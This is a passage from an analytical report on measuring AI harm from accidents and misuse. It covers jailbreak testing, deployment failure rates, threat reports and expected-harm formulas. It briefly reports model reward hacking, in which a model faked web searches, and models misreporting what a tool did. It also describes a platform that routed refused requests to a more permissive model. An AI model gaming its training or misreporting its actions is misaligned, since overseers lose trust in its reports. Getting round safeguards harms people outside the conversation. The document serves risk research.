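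Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that testers define what they are measuring before they start, and report the judge's errors separately for each system and each attack method. They add that a bad comparison often can't be corrected afterwards unless the testers kept very detailed records. A developer could help by publishing the result of every attempt, which would let readers calculate the rate for the number of attempts they care about.

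### When the testers find nothing

As Kaur pointed out, testers may find nothing because their attacks were weak. In July 2026 the research organisation FAR.AI published *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, which compares four leading models under identical conditions. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack that FAR.AI ran, and it found no universal jailbreak for either below an estimated cost of $14,000. This is useful evidence about attackers with FAR.AI's methods and that much money, but a better attacker might achieve more for the same amount.

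Stronger attackers sometimes appear after a test is done. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that finds universal jailbreaks for the best-defended systems. The experts whose times to find jailbreaks the institute reported in 2025 didn't have this technique.

A good result against one kind of attack also does not imply a good result against another. FAR.AI tested whether a user could get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. In Anthropic's fixed test, the attacker instead hides instructions in material that the model reads. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in 20.0% of cases within 15 attempts on that test, ten times the rate for Claude Opus 5.

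Testers and criminals also have different incentives. Contest players can make hundreds of attempts and lose only time, so they may search more thoroughly than a criminal who has to buy a new account after every ban. However, they are competing with each other, so they have little reason to share a discovery before the contest ends. When AISI finds a weakness, the developer hears about it and can fix it, but when a criminal finds one, other criminals may hear about it first. In that case, the success rate that matters is closer to the nearly 100% of the replayed attacks than to the 3.4% of the live competition.

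AISI points out that a model's compliance doesn't show whether its answer was accurate or whether a novice could have used it. Tests with volunteers and hired experts also can't show how many people would attack a real service or what they would want from it.

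## Accidental harm and misuse observed in deployed systems

Developers can estimate some of a deployed system's failure rates from their own logs, which record users' requests and the system's responses. These logs are fairly good evidence about accidental harm but much weaker evidence about misuse.

### Users in distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how many ChatGPT users show signs of a mental-health emergency or an unhealthy attachment to the system. The numbers of people in the table are calculated assuming 800 million weekly users. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) gives a higher total.

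| Possible signs of | Share of users in a week | Implied number of people | Share of messages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

Some people show more than one sign, so adding the rows would count them twice.

These figures give the size of each group (w_g), not its failure rate, since many of the people in it may have received good answers. OpenAI also reported that an update had cut unsatisfactory answers in these areas by 65% to 80%, but it didn't publish the rate before or after.

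If OpenAI's detection system wrongly flagged one ordinary message in 10,000, those mistakes alone would produce the whole 0.01% figure for psychosis and mania. OpenAI says it has to accept some false alarms to catch enough real cases and that its estimates may change materially, but it gave no margin of error. The clinicians who rated the model's answers agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time.

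OpenAI also tested its models on more than 1,000 mental-health conversations chosen because they were likely to draw bad answers. The failure rate on these fell from 73% to 8%, an 89% reduction, compared with an estimated 65% reduction in failures in real traffic. OpenAI warns that error rates on such tests don't represent average traffic, and evidently the size of the improvement doesn't either.

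### Forecasting failures before release

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, measured failure rates using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four OpenAI releases between August 2025 and March 2026. They picked user messages at random, deleted everything after them, and had a newer model write the next answer. Another model checked that answer for 20 kinds of failure. Once the newer model was in use, the researchers applied the same checks to its real answers.

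The table gives some of the results for GPT-5.4, in failures per 100,000 answers. The last column shows the factor by which the forecast was too high or too low.

| Kind of failure | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual | Error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Presenting made-up facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 |
| Misreporting what a tool did | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0 |
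| Disallowed sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 | 1.2 |
| Using the browser as a calculator while appearing to search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.0 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.0 |
| Reinforcing delusions or mania | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 | 1.7 |
| Unsafe help with self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 | 1.5 |

A rate of 5.2 per 100,000 means 5,200 flagged answers in every 100 million. The rate is based on only about 36 flagged answers in a sample of 700,000, so it could easily be off by a quarter by chance.

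The researchers registered a first set of forecasts before GPT-5.4 came out, then improved the simulation and registered these in April 2026. That was after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the real results, so the test is still fair. Over three releases, the correlation between forecast and actual rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This is less impressive than it sounds, because some failures are a hundred times as common as others and any sensible forecast would reflect that. For GPT-5.4, the simulation did no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay where it was for GPT-5.2, but it came closer in eight of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

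It also predicted the direction of large changes much better than OpenAI's usual hard test, which consists of real prompts on which earlier models had failed. On that test, GPT-5.4 failed more often on violent content (16.9%) than on sexual content (6.7%), but in real traffic, failures involving sexual content were eight times as common as those involving violence. The hard test produced no failures for non-violent wrongdoing, while real traffic had 11.4 per 100,000 answers. A developer can't measure an average failure rate using only hard cases, or a worst-group rate using only ordinary traffic.

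The sample left out business accounts, the coding tool Codex, products that other companies build on OpenAI's models, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The rates therefore describe only part of OpenAI's traffic, and they depend on the grading model, which can make mistakes.

### Conversations that could mislead the user

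Sharma and colleagues looked for subtler harm in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. One model screened out clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated the rest on a four-step scale from "none" to "severe". It rated 0.076% of conversations, about one in 1,300, as having severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, for example because Claude had confirmed a delusion. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations daily.

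That figure counts conversations that could do harm. In 0.048% of conversations, the researchers found signs that a user had actually adopted a distorted belief or acted on one. They think the true rate is probably higher, because someone who regrets following Claude's advice may never come back to mention it.

The screening step kept almost 90% of the conversations it should have kept. Over 95% of the model's ratings were within one step of human ratings. This suggests that large errors are rare, but a single step separates "moderate" from "severe".

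### When the average is the right estimate

Multiplying the average failure rate by the number of requests gives the expected number of failures. This number is also a good estimate of accidental harm if users choose their inputs without regard to whether the system will fail, the mix of traffic is stable, and harms add up across users.

The evidence that the mix of inputs stays stable over a few months is fairly good. Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 on conversations from GPT-5.2's period and then on conversations from its own period, so that only the inputs differed. They conclude that if the simulation had matched the real service perfectly, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The factor-of-21 error for the calculator failure came mainly from differences between the simulated and real environments.

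They also tried WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, whose users got free access to older models in return for sharing their chats. The average error was a factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for recent traffic, so even old conversations from a different set of people give a rough idea of today's accidental failures. Rates often varied more from week to week than between releases, though OpenAI was also adjusting the system during those weeks. There is less reason for confidence over longer periods. Sharma and colleagues found that moderate or severe potential for harm became more common between late 2024 and late 2025 in conversations that Claude users had rated, but they couldn't tell whether the models or the people giving ratings had changed.

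Adding up harms works best when each failure does about as much harm as the others and affects a different person. That is roughly true of made-up facts in homework answers, but much less so for people in crisis. If the average ChatGPT user sends 20 messages a week, OpenAI's figures for suicide imply about seven worrying messages a week from each of the 0.15% of users with signs of planning or intent. If the same messages had come from users at random, about 1% of users would have sent one. OpenAI's figures for users and messages use slightly different definitions, but the risk clearly falls on the same people repeatedly. Sharma and colleagues argue that repeated harms of this kind compound, because people who act on a false belief change their own circumstances and then have to live in them.

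Very rare disasters are another exception. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of one million conversations has only about a 10% chance of including it.

### Who is in the weak group

An average failure rate can correctly predict the total number of failures without showing which users are harmed. About 40% of the Claude conversations were about software, and less than 1% of those had a moderate or severe potential to mislead the user or take over their decisions. The rate was about 8% for conversations about relationships and lifestyle. If conversations were independent, someone who had ten about a failing marriage would have a 57% chance of at least one with this potential, compared with less than 10% for a programmer who had ten about software.

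The rate also rose with the user's vulnerability, and about one conversation in 300 showed signs of the severe form. A weak group can also be defined by language, as with Bengali prompts to ChatGPT in the accidental condition that Deng and colleagues tested. OpenAI reports on its alignment blog that conversations in which the user's mood worsens are about twice as likely to contain breaches of its rules for model behaviour. That group is less useful for predicting breaches, since the breach may have upset the user.

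A developer would most like to know the failure rate among people in crisis. Dividing the failures that Williams and colleagues found by the share of messages that OpenAI flagged in October 2025 may not give a reliable estimate of that rate.

| | Failures per 100,000 answers | Flagged messages per 100,000 | Apparent failure rate in the group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Suicide and self-harm | 3.7 | 50 | 7% |
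| Psychosis, mania and delusions | 5.2 | 10 | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | 32.1 | 30 | 107% |

A failure rate can't be 107%, so the two sets of figures are inconsistent. They cover different months and models and use different definitions, and the other two results are no more trustworthy. OpenAI could calculate the real rates from its logs. Until a developer publishes such rates, outsiders know roughly how many people are in the weak group and how often the system fails overall, but not how often it fails for that group.

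### Selection without malice

The assumption that users choose inputs without regard to failure is often wrong, and it can be wrong even when they mean no harm. Sharma and colleagues found that in the conversations most likely to distort a user's view of reality, the user typically asked for confirmation, received it and built on it. Most of these conversations got worse as they went on. The users kept returning to the inputs on which the system failed, though nobody was attacking it.

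People can also repeat a request that a system refuses. If each try has an independent 5% chance of getting the help they want, ten tries have a 40% chance of getting it at least once, even though the developer still records a failure rate of 5% per request. Sharing a wording that works has a larger effect, because other users then start with it.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a platform that let dozens of life scientists use several AI models in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its service. If Claude would refuse a biology request, a mechanism added by the platform's developer sent it to a competitor's more permissive model, so the scientists didn't have to look for one themselves. A test of the software failed if such a request reached Claude. The operator was knowingly evading Anthropic's rules, but Anthropic does not claim that the scientists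 intended harm.

Suppose one model answers 1% of the requests it should refuse, a second answers 2%, and a third answers 60%. If refusals are independent, a request that goes to each model in turn gets an answer about 61% of the time. The developer of the safest model will correctly see a 1% failure rate in its own logs, but people using the platform will get a failure rate close to that of the worst model.

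Training can also select for failures. Williams and colleagues class the calculator failure in the forecasts, which appeared with GPT-5.1, as reward hacking. In reward hacking, a model learns behaviour that scores well in training but isn't what the developer wanted. Here the model's answers are the inputs, and the program that scores them is the system that fails.

A scoring program with a very low error rate can still reward mostly bad answers when good answers are rare. Suppose the program accepts every good answer and one in every 1,000 bad answers, and the task is so hard that only one answer in 10,000 is good. Out of 10,000 answers, the program accepts one good answer and about ten bad ones, so about 91% of the answers rewarded in training are bad.

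Developers who optimise for user approval could also raise the failure rate unintentionally. Conversations that Sharma and colleagues flagged as potentially harmful got a higher share of approving ratings than the average conversation, and developers commonly use human feedback in training. In a separate test on artificial prompts, a model trained to prefer helpful, honest and harmless answers sometimes preferred the answers with more potential for harm. These findings don't prove that ratings caused the rise in flagged conversations.

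### Banned accounts

Developers also publish reports on people they have caught misusing their systems. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) has the largest published set of cases, covering 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. These are only a subset of the accounts banned for such activity in that period, chosen because investigators knew enough about how each one had been used.

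Most other reports describe a few cases in detail. OpenAI's June 2026 report, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*, covers two clusters of accounts. Anthropic's September 2026 report covers operations from the previous eight months, including hacking, fraud and surveillance. Anthropic says these are the most notable and novel cases it found, not typical misuse.

Banned operators often return. After Anthropic shut down the platform for life scientists in May 2026, the operator was back within days, and within weeks was using new accounts under new identities. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes the return of an influence operation, probably from Russia, that used ChatGPT to write prompts for other companies' video models. The number of banned accounts is a poor guide to the number of people using them, because one operator may have many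 accounts and a reseller's account may serve a dozen customers.

According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, the company finds suspicious activity through its own detection tools, its enforcement team, intelligence partners and public sources. All of these catch careless people more easily than careful ones. Anthropic observes that open malicious intent is often a sign of an unsophisticated actor, because sophisticated actors make their requests look legitimate.

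### Misuse that nobody counts

Suppose 1,000 careless attackers and 100 careful ones use a service, and the developer catches 60% of the careless and 5% of the careful. Its report will describe 600 careless attackers and five careful ones. Careful attackers make up less than 1% of the report but 9% of the real total. If the developer later catches 20% of the careful attackers, their share of the report rises almost fourfold, although the attackers haven't changed.

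Trends in observed misuse are hard to interpret. Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score, and the share with medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year they studied to 56% in the second. They accept that better detection may have contributed. They also found a shift towards work inside networks that attackers had already broken into, which is harder to explain by better detection alone. The most dangerous accounts didn't stand out by the number of techniques they used. The account with the highest possible score used 30, and dozens of medium-risk accounts each used about as many.

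A developer could estimate how much misuse it misses by comparing the accounts its automated tools find with those found through outside tips. Suppose the tools find 600 accounts, tips lead to 100, and 30 accounts are on both lists. The tools then caught 30% of the accounts found through tips. If they catch 30% of all malicious accounts, there are about 2,000 in total. This estimate would probably be too low, because someone careful enough to avoid the tools is likely to avoid being reported as well. Guru and colleagues don't say how many of the 832 accounts came from each source, so outsiders can't make the calculation.

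Any method that looks at one exchange at a time will miss some misuse. In one of Anthropic's cases, a company ran more than 20 dating apps in which Claude played over 4,700 fictitious people. In two weeks of April 2026, these characters sent about 2.4 million messages and talked to at least 25,000 real people, although the company advertised its service as fully human. The instructions to Claude looked like those for an ordinary role-playing service, and no single exchange revealed the fraud. A grader like the one Williams and colleagues used would probably have passed nearly all of the messages.

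In other cases, attackers used keys stolen from Anthropic's customers, so their requests were mixed with the customers' own. A team that wrote software for military drones used eight of its nine accounts only for ordinary freelance work. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers' activity is rarely confined to one platform and sometimes involves more than one AI model, so each developer may see only part of an operation.

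Studies of average traffic tend to leave out misuse. Sharma and colleagues removed conversations with users who showed malicious intent. Williams and colleagues left out Codex. Of the accounts that Guru and colleagues studied, 80% had misused Claude Code, Anthropic's equivalent of Codex. Both exclusions are reasonable for studying ordinary chats, but they make the averages even less informative about attackers.

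Misuse is presumably a tiny share of all traffic, but that alone is not evidence that the risk is low. Accidental bad advice from a chatbot usually harms the person who asked for it, while misuse mostly harms people who aren't users, and one user can harm many of them. One hacktivist in Anthropic's report took about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions. His requests would barely affect an average over millions of conversations.

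The number of victims doesn't show how much of the harm was due to the AI system. That depends on counterfactual uplift, the part of an attacker's success that would have been impossible without the system. In threat reports, investigators can usually give only their own judgement of this uplift. For example, Anthropic judged that Claude had given mainly clerical help to one researcher working on a dangerous virus, whom safeguards had restricted to the company's weakest models.

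## Estimates that count accidents and attacks separately

Because ordinary users and attackers send different inputs, a developer can estimate the harm from accidents and from misuse separately and add the two:

expected harm = accidents + misuse

accidents = benign requests × average failure rate × harm per failure

misuse = attackers × chance of success within the attempt budget × harm per success × counterfactual uplift

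The estimate includes counterfactual uplift, which is the share of the harm that attackers could not have done without the system. It is 1 if they could have done no harm without the system, and 0 if they could have done just as much.

Suppose the three-group system answers one million benign requests and each accidental failure does one unit of harm. Ten attackers also make 100 tries each, and any attacker who succeeds at least once does 100 units of harm in total.

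| | Accidents | Misuse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attackers succeed at the average rate | 69 | 6.9 |
| Attackers use group C | 69 | 994 |
| Attackers use group C, and only 5% of their success is counterfactual | 69 | 50 |

Using the average failure rate makes misuse look a tenth as harmful as accidents, when it could be 14 times as harmful. But if 95% of the harm from misuse would have happened anyway, accidents are the bigger problem, even though attackers succeed just as often.

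The figure of 994 also depends on the attackers already knowing about C. If they had to search for it among 200 groups, each attacker would have only about a 2.5% chance of success within 100 tries, and misuse would total about 25 units before adjusting for uplift.

The number of attackers is usually the hardest input to estimate, so a developer can instead calculate how many it would take for misuse to exceed accidents. In this example, one attacker is enough if all the success is counterfactual, and 14 are enough if only 5% is. A developer who doesn't know whether a service has 50 attackers or 500 can still be fairly confident that it has more than 14.

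### Counting attackers instead of requests

Developers often know more about requests than about people, so it is tempting to ask what share of requests comes from attackers. Let a be that share, A the average failure rate and M the worst-group rate. Per request received, attackers who use the worst group cause a × M failures and ordinary users cause (1 − a) × A. The two are equal when

a = A / (A + M)

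In the example, this threshold is about 0.14%, or one request in 727. When attackers send more than that share of requests, they cause most of the system's failures. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two failure rates, so a system that failed equally often in every group would have a threshold of 50%.

The ten attackers send 1,000 of the 1,001,000 requests, just under 0.1%. They cause about 50 failures, fewer than the 69 accidental ones, but can do far more harm. Multiplying their 50 failures by 100 units gives 5,000, which is too high because it counts about five successes for each attacker when one was enough.

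The next table keeps the number of attack requests at 1,000, all in group C and all independent, and varies how many people send them. It counts all the harm as counterfactual.

| Attackers | Tries each | Expected failures | Attackers who succeed | Harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1,000 | 50 | 1 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 50 | 9.9 | 994 |
| 100 | 10 | 50 | 40 | 4,013 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 50 | 50 | 5,000 |

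The logs would contain the same number of requests and failures in every row, but the harm differs by a factor of 50. Request counts also depend on when attackers stop. If each of the ten attackers stops at the first success, together they send only about 200 requests, or 0.02% of the total, and the harm is still 994.

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an eleven-month gap, ending in April 2026, in the classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons. The risk depended on how many of the contractors wanted to build such a weapon rather than on the number of chats, and quite possibly none of them did.

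Some attackers gain each time the system fails. A fraudster who needs thousands of messages does more harm when it fails 50 times than when it fails once, so counting failures is right for that kind of misuse.

### What attackers could have done anyway

Let s1 be the chance that an attacker causes the harm with the system's help and s0 the chance without it. Counterfactual uplift is then

(s1 − s0) / s1

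If an attacker's chance of causing harm rises from 19% to 20%, the uplift is 5%. Multiplying the uplift by s1 gives s1 − s0, so the misuse term is the number of attackers times the extra chance of harm that the system gives each of them. Attackers who get an answer from the system can still fail at later steps, so the 100 units in the example must be an average over everyone who gets an answer, including those who fail.

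In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that harmful capability uplift should become a core safety metric and be measured with human participants. They define it as the increase in a user's ability to cause harm "beyond what conventional tools already enable".

*The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) describes a 2023 exercise in which MIT students got chatbots to suggest four potential pandemic pathogens. The exercise attracted policymakers' attention, but nobody had checked whether the students would have done as well with a search engine. Later studies that made this comparison had less clear results.

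The result also depends on what the attacker would have used instead. If an attacker has a 2% chance of success with conventional tools, 8% with the other AI models on the market, and 10% with a new one, the new model's uplift is 80% compared with conventional tools but only 20% compared with the other models. If every developer used its rivals' models as the baseline, each could truthfully report a small uplift even though together they had raised the risk fourfold or more.

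Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) partly addresses this by committing the company to report absolute risk as well as its own marginal contribution. If Anthropic relies heavily on the marginal argument to go ahead, its board and a separate trust must explicitly approve. The company's August report covered both kinds of risk, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). For novel chemical and biological weapons, the policy uses a different baseline, a world in which the best available AI models are those of 2023.

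Uplift also has to include people who wouldn't have tried without the system. If the system attracts ten such people, each as capable as the original ten attackers, all of their success counts as uplift. In the example, misuse then rises from 50 to about 1,044, even though the uplift for the original ten is still only 5%.

Estimates of harm from accidents, like estimates of harm from misuse, need to be corrected for harm that would have happened anyway. A parent who gets a wrong dose from a chatbot, for example, might have found the same wrong dose on a website. A developer who makes this correction only for misuse will understate the importance of misuse relative to accidents.

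### From testers' hours to expected harm

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes two kinds for misuse. A developer can argue that the model lacks the ability to help attackers, meaning that uplift is close to zero. If the model has the ability, the developer must argue that safeguards keep attackers from using it.

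The example by Clymer and colleagues is of the latter kind, and it turns the hours that testers spend on getting around safeguards into an estimate of annual harm. It concerns novices with less than $30,000 who work for more than two weeks on a large-scale attack. Write n for the expected number of such attempts a year, D for the expected damage from a success, p(t) for the chance of success after t days of work, and f(t) for the distribution of the time attackers are willing to invest. Then

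expected annual harm = n × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

The developer calculates this once for a world without the assistant and once for the assistant with its safeguards. The difference is the uplift. (The published equation for the world without the assistant contains the curve for an unrestricted assistant, apparently by mistake.)

In this model, safeguards delay the attacker. Suppose an attacker needs r requests to reach a given chance of success and would make Q requests a day. With an unrestricted assistant, this takes r/Q days. With safeguards, it takes r/Q + E(r) days, where E(r) is the time needed to get r requests past the safeguards. Testers have to estimate E(r).

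In an invented example, an attacker needs 180 requests, at three a day, and then has a 10% chance of success. The testers find that evading the safeguards 180 times takes 90 days. Attackers make ten attempts a year, and each success does 100 units of harm.

| | Days needed | Attackers who persist that long | Expected annual harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No assistant | 200 | 2% | 2 |
| Assistant without safeguards | 60 | 50% | 50 |
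| Assistant with safeguards | 150 | 5% | 5 |

The safeguards reduce the uplift from 48 to 3, but the testers measured only the 90 days. If 10% of attackers, rather than 5%, would persist for 150 days, the uplift is 8, and testing would not reveal the mistake. Experts also have to estimate the number of attempts, the damage, and the chance of success without the assistant.

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the model and say that some are false but that a developer can make all of them conservative. One is that attackers send the same requests as they would to an unrestricted assistant but take longer. If evasion took 170 days, the total would be 230 days, longer than working without the assistant. The formula would then give a negative uplift, but the true uplift would be zero because a rational attacker would work without the assistant.

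Assuming a fixed number of attempts is more worrying, because it leaves out people who try only because the assistant exists. The developer could allow for them by using a higher number of attempts in the calculation with the assistant than in the one without it, but somebody would have to guess how much higher.

### Experts' estimates and developers' thresholds

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, let the number of attackers change. They modeled nine kinds of cyberattack, each with four factors: the number of attackers, attempts per attacker per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does. They estimated each factor for attackers who make little or no use of AI, then estimated how it would change if AI systems reached given scores on two hacking benchmarks. Because the factors multiply,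 expected damage would roughly double if AI raised each one by 20%.

Nine security experts gave estimates for one kind of attack, discussed them, and estimated again. Language models acting as experts helped extend the estimates to the other kinds. In seven of the nine risk models, the AI systems of the time raised expected damage, and no single factor explained most of the increase. The experts disagreed much more about numbers of attackers, attempts and damage than about probabilities, partly because a probability can't exceed 1. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions. They published them because specific numbers let experts find out exactly where they disagree.

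Goldstein and Sastry ask a question that comes before any of these calculations, which is whether bad actors are likely to use a system for a given purpose at all. Their answer has three stages:

- Plausibility: can the system do it even once?
- Performance: how well, reliably and cheaply does it do so, compared with other tools?
- Observed use: do people actually use it that way?

Analysts may misjudge how attackers will behave by assuming that attackers think as they do. In the 1980s, American officials feared that publishing encryption code would help the Soviet Union break into US networks, but the threat that emerged was criminals using encryption to hide. Data on actual use corrects such errors, but only for misuse that somebody detects, and it may not apply to the next system. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) notes that only one of its misuse cases involved Fable or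 Mythos-class models. This doesn't tell us how many attackers will use those models once they become familiar with them.

Developers' own frameworks mostly set thresholds instead of estimating harm. Anthropic's policy has one for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. For these models, Anthropic recommends that a developer make a "strong argument" that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects to meet this standard itself but doesn't guarantee it, because attackers keep adapting. It also concedes that developers may have very different ideas of what good risk assessment looks like, and would prefer third parties to judge the arguments.

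OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines a High level of capability, at which a model could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a Critical level, at which it could open new ones. OpenAI (2026) still calls its *Preparedness Framework* the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Under that framework, the company doesn't release a High model until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. A critic writing as ailabwatch objects in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that this wording could serve as the standard for any level of danger. The objection is fair because two people could agree on every input to the misuse term and still disagree on whether the result was sufficiently small.

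An advantage of thresholds is that a developer can act on them before it has any estimate. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, based on a few days of internal results and expert assessments, it could not rule out Critical capabilities in its forthcoming model Astra. In that time, nobody could have estimated the number of attackers and how much the model would help them.

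| | Starting point | Left to judgement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clymer and colleagues | Time testers need to evade safeguards | Number of attempts, damage, attackers' persistence, success without the assistant |
| Murray and colleagues | Benchmark scores | How the scores change each of the four factors |
| Goldstein and Sastry | Tests, experiments and known cases | Which misuses to examine, attackers' intentions, undetected cases |
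| Anthropic | A model's capabilities | What makes an argument strong or an increase in risk significant |
| OpenAI | A model's capabilities | When risk is sufficiently small |

### What caution costs ordinary users

The most practical objection to worst-group figures is that they make developers too cautious. A developer who sees a 5% failure rate for group C may refuse everything in C, although 95% of the ordinary requests in that group would have received acceptable answers. Clymer and colleagues have a related worry that very conservative estimates from their own method could amount to "crying wolf" and burden companies unnecessarily. Conservative assumptions also multiply, so if experts double each of five inputs to be safe, the estimate is 32 times too high.

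Estimating the two terms separately lets a developer compare safeguards by the harm each one prevents. The next table compares four policies for the example system, with the same ten attackers and an uplift of either 100% or 5%.

| | Accidents | Misuse, 100% uplift | Misuse, 5% uplift | Good answers lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No change | 69 | 994 | 50 | 0 |
| A filter that halves every group's failure rate but wrongly refuses 1% of benign requests | 34 | 920 | 46 | 10,000 |
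| Refuse everything in C | 19 | 10 | 0.5 | 950 |
| Refuse everything in C except from verified users | 59 | 108 | 5 | 190 |

The filter halves accidents but hardly affects misuse, because an attacker with 100 tries can fail more often and still succeed. Refusing everything in C sends the attackers to group B, where each has only a 1% chance. This prevents 1,034 units of harm if uplift is 100% and 99 if uplift is 5%. At 5% uplift, refusing all of C is worthwhile only if losing a good answer is less than about a tenth as bad as an accidental failure.

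The last row assumes that 80% of C's ordinary traffic comes from people who can prove a legitimate need, and that one attacker in ten also gets verified. Anthropic's policy similarly allows exemptions from its classifiers for trusted users. Ending the exemption would prevent another 138 units of harm at 100% uplift but lose another 760 good answers. The one attacker in ten who gets verified accounts for most of the remaining misuse, so the value of the exemption depends on how well verification screens out attackers.

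Uplift also determines where refusals are useful. Suppose two topics have equal numbers of attackers and equally harmful attacks. The system fails 30% of the time on the first topic, but the information is in any library, so uplift is only 1%. On the second, it fails 2% of the time and uplift is 50%. An attacker with 100 tries will almost certainly succeed on the library topic and has an 87% chance on the second, so the expected harm from the system's failures is about 43 times as high on the second topic. A developer who looked only at failure rates would put the strictest refusals on the library topic, where they would inconvenience users and prevent almost no harm.

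This is a good reply to the objection, but it works only if someone estimates the value of a lost answer. Neither Goldstein and Sastry nor Anthropic's policy gives a figure. Goldstein and Sastry suggest that the severity of observed misuse should help decide how much friction for users is justified, and the policy requires the company's Risk Reports to explain why the benefits of its models justify the risks.

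An average can also understate the harm from refusals. If C is a language, refusing every request in C affects only 0.1% of benign requests but denies its speakers the whole service.

### When one success is enough for everyone

Some harms are so large that even a very small chance of them can dominate the estimate. If a successful attack did 10 million units of harm instead of 100, misuse would equal the 69 units of harm from accidents if the system added only about one in 1.5 million to each of the ten attackers' chances of success. No test could establish that the chance is lower than that, because showing it with 95% confidence would take more than four million independent attacks, each as good as a real one, without a single success.

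For a harm like a pandemic, the first success may cause most of the damage. Adding up successful attackers then overstates the total harm, just as adding up one attacker's repeated successes does. The more relevant measure is the chance that anyone succeeds. If a safeguard cuts each attacker's chance from 50% to 5%, the chance of at least one success falls from 99.9% to 40% with ten independent attackers, but with a hundred it is still 99.4%. The expected number of successes falls tenfold in both cases, so it would overstate the gain in safety.

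Fixing weaknesses as they are found is much less useful here. The developer in the safety case by Clymer and colleagues promises to bring risk back down within a month. In their simulation, which uses illustrative inputs, risk exceeds the limit three months after a universal jailbreak appears, so a month is fast enough. But they assume that the jailbreak doesn't prompt more people to try and that an attack takes weeks of work. They say that this kind of safety case is hard to make if a small number of requests can do great harm, and they leave harms that unfold quickly as an open problem.

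*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* expresses less concern about biological, chemical and cyber misuse of models that developers run on their own servers, arguing that small-scale misuse will probably come first and that the developer will notice it and can withdraw the model. This is plausible for cyberattacks, which leave traces and have victims who complain. It is less convincing for a weapon built in private, because the first sign of misuse might be an attack, and developers tend to miss the most careful attackers.

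A developer can't do much about the size of the harm, but other people can. Clymer and colleagues point out that measures such as hardening critical infrastructure reduce the damage from a successful attack or the chance that an attack works, whether or not the attacker uses an AI assistant. In the misuse term, halving the harm per success has the same effect as halving the number of attackers, and it doesn't require identifying them.
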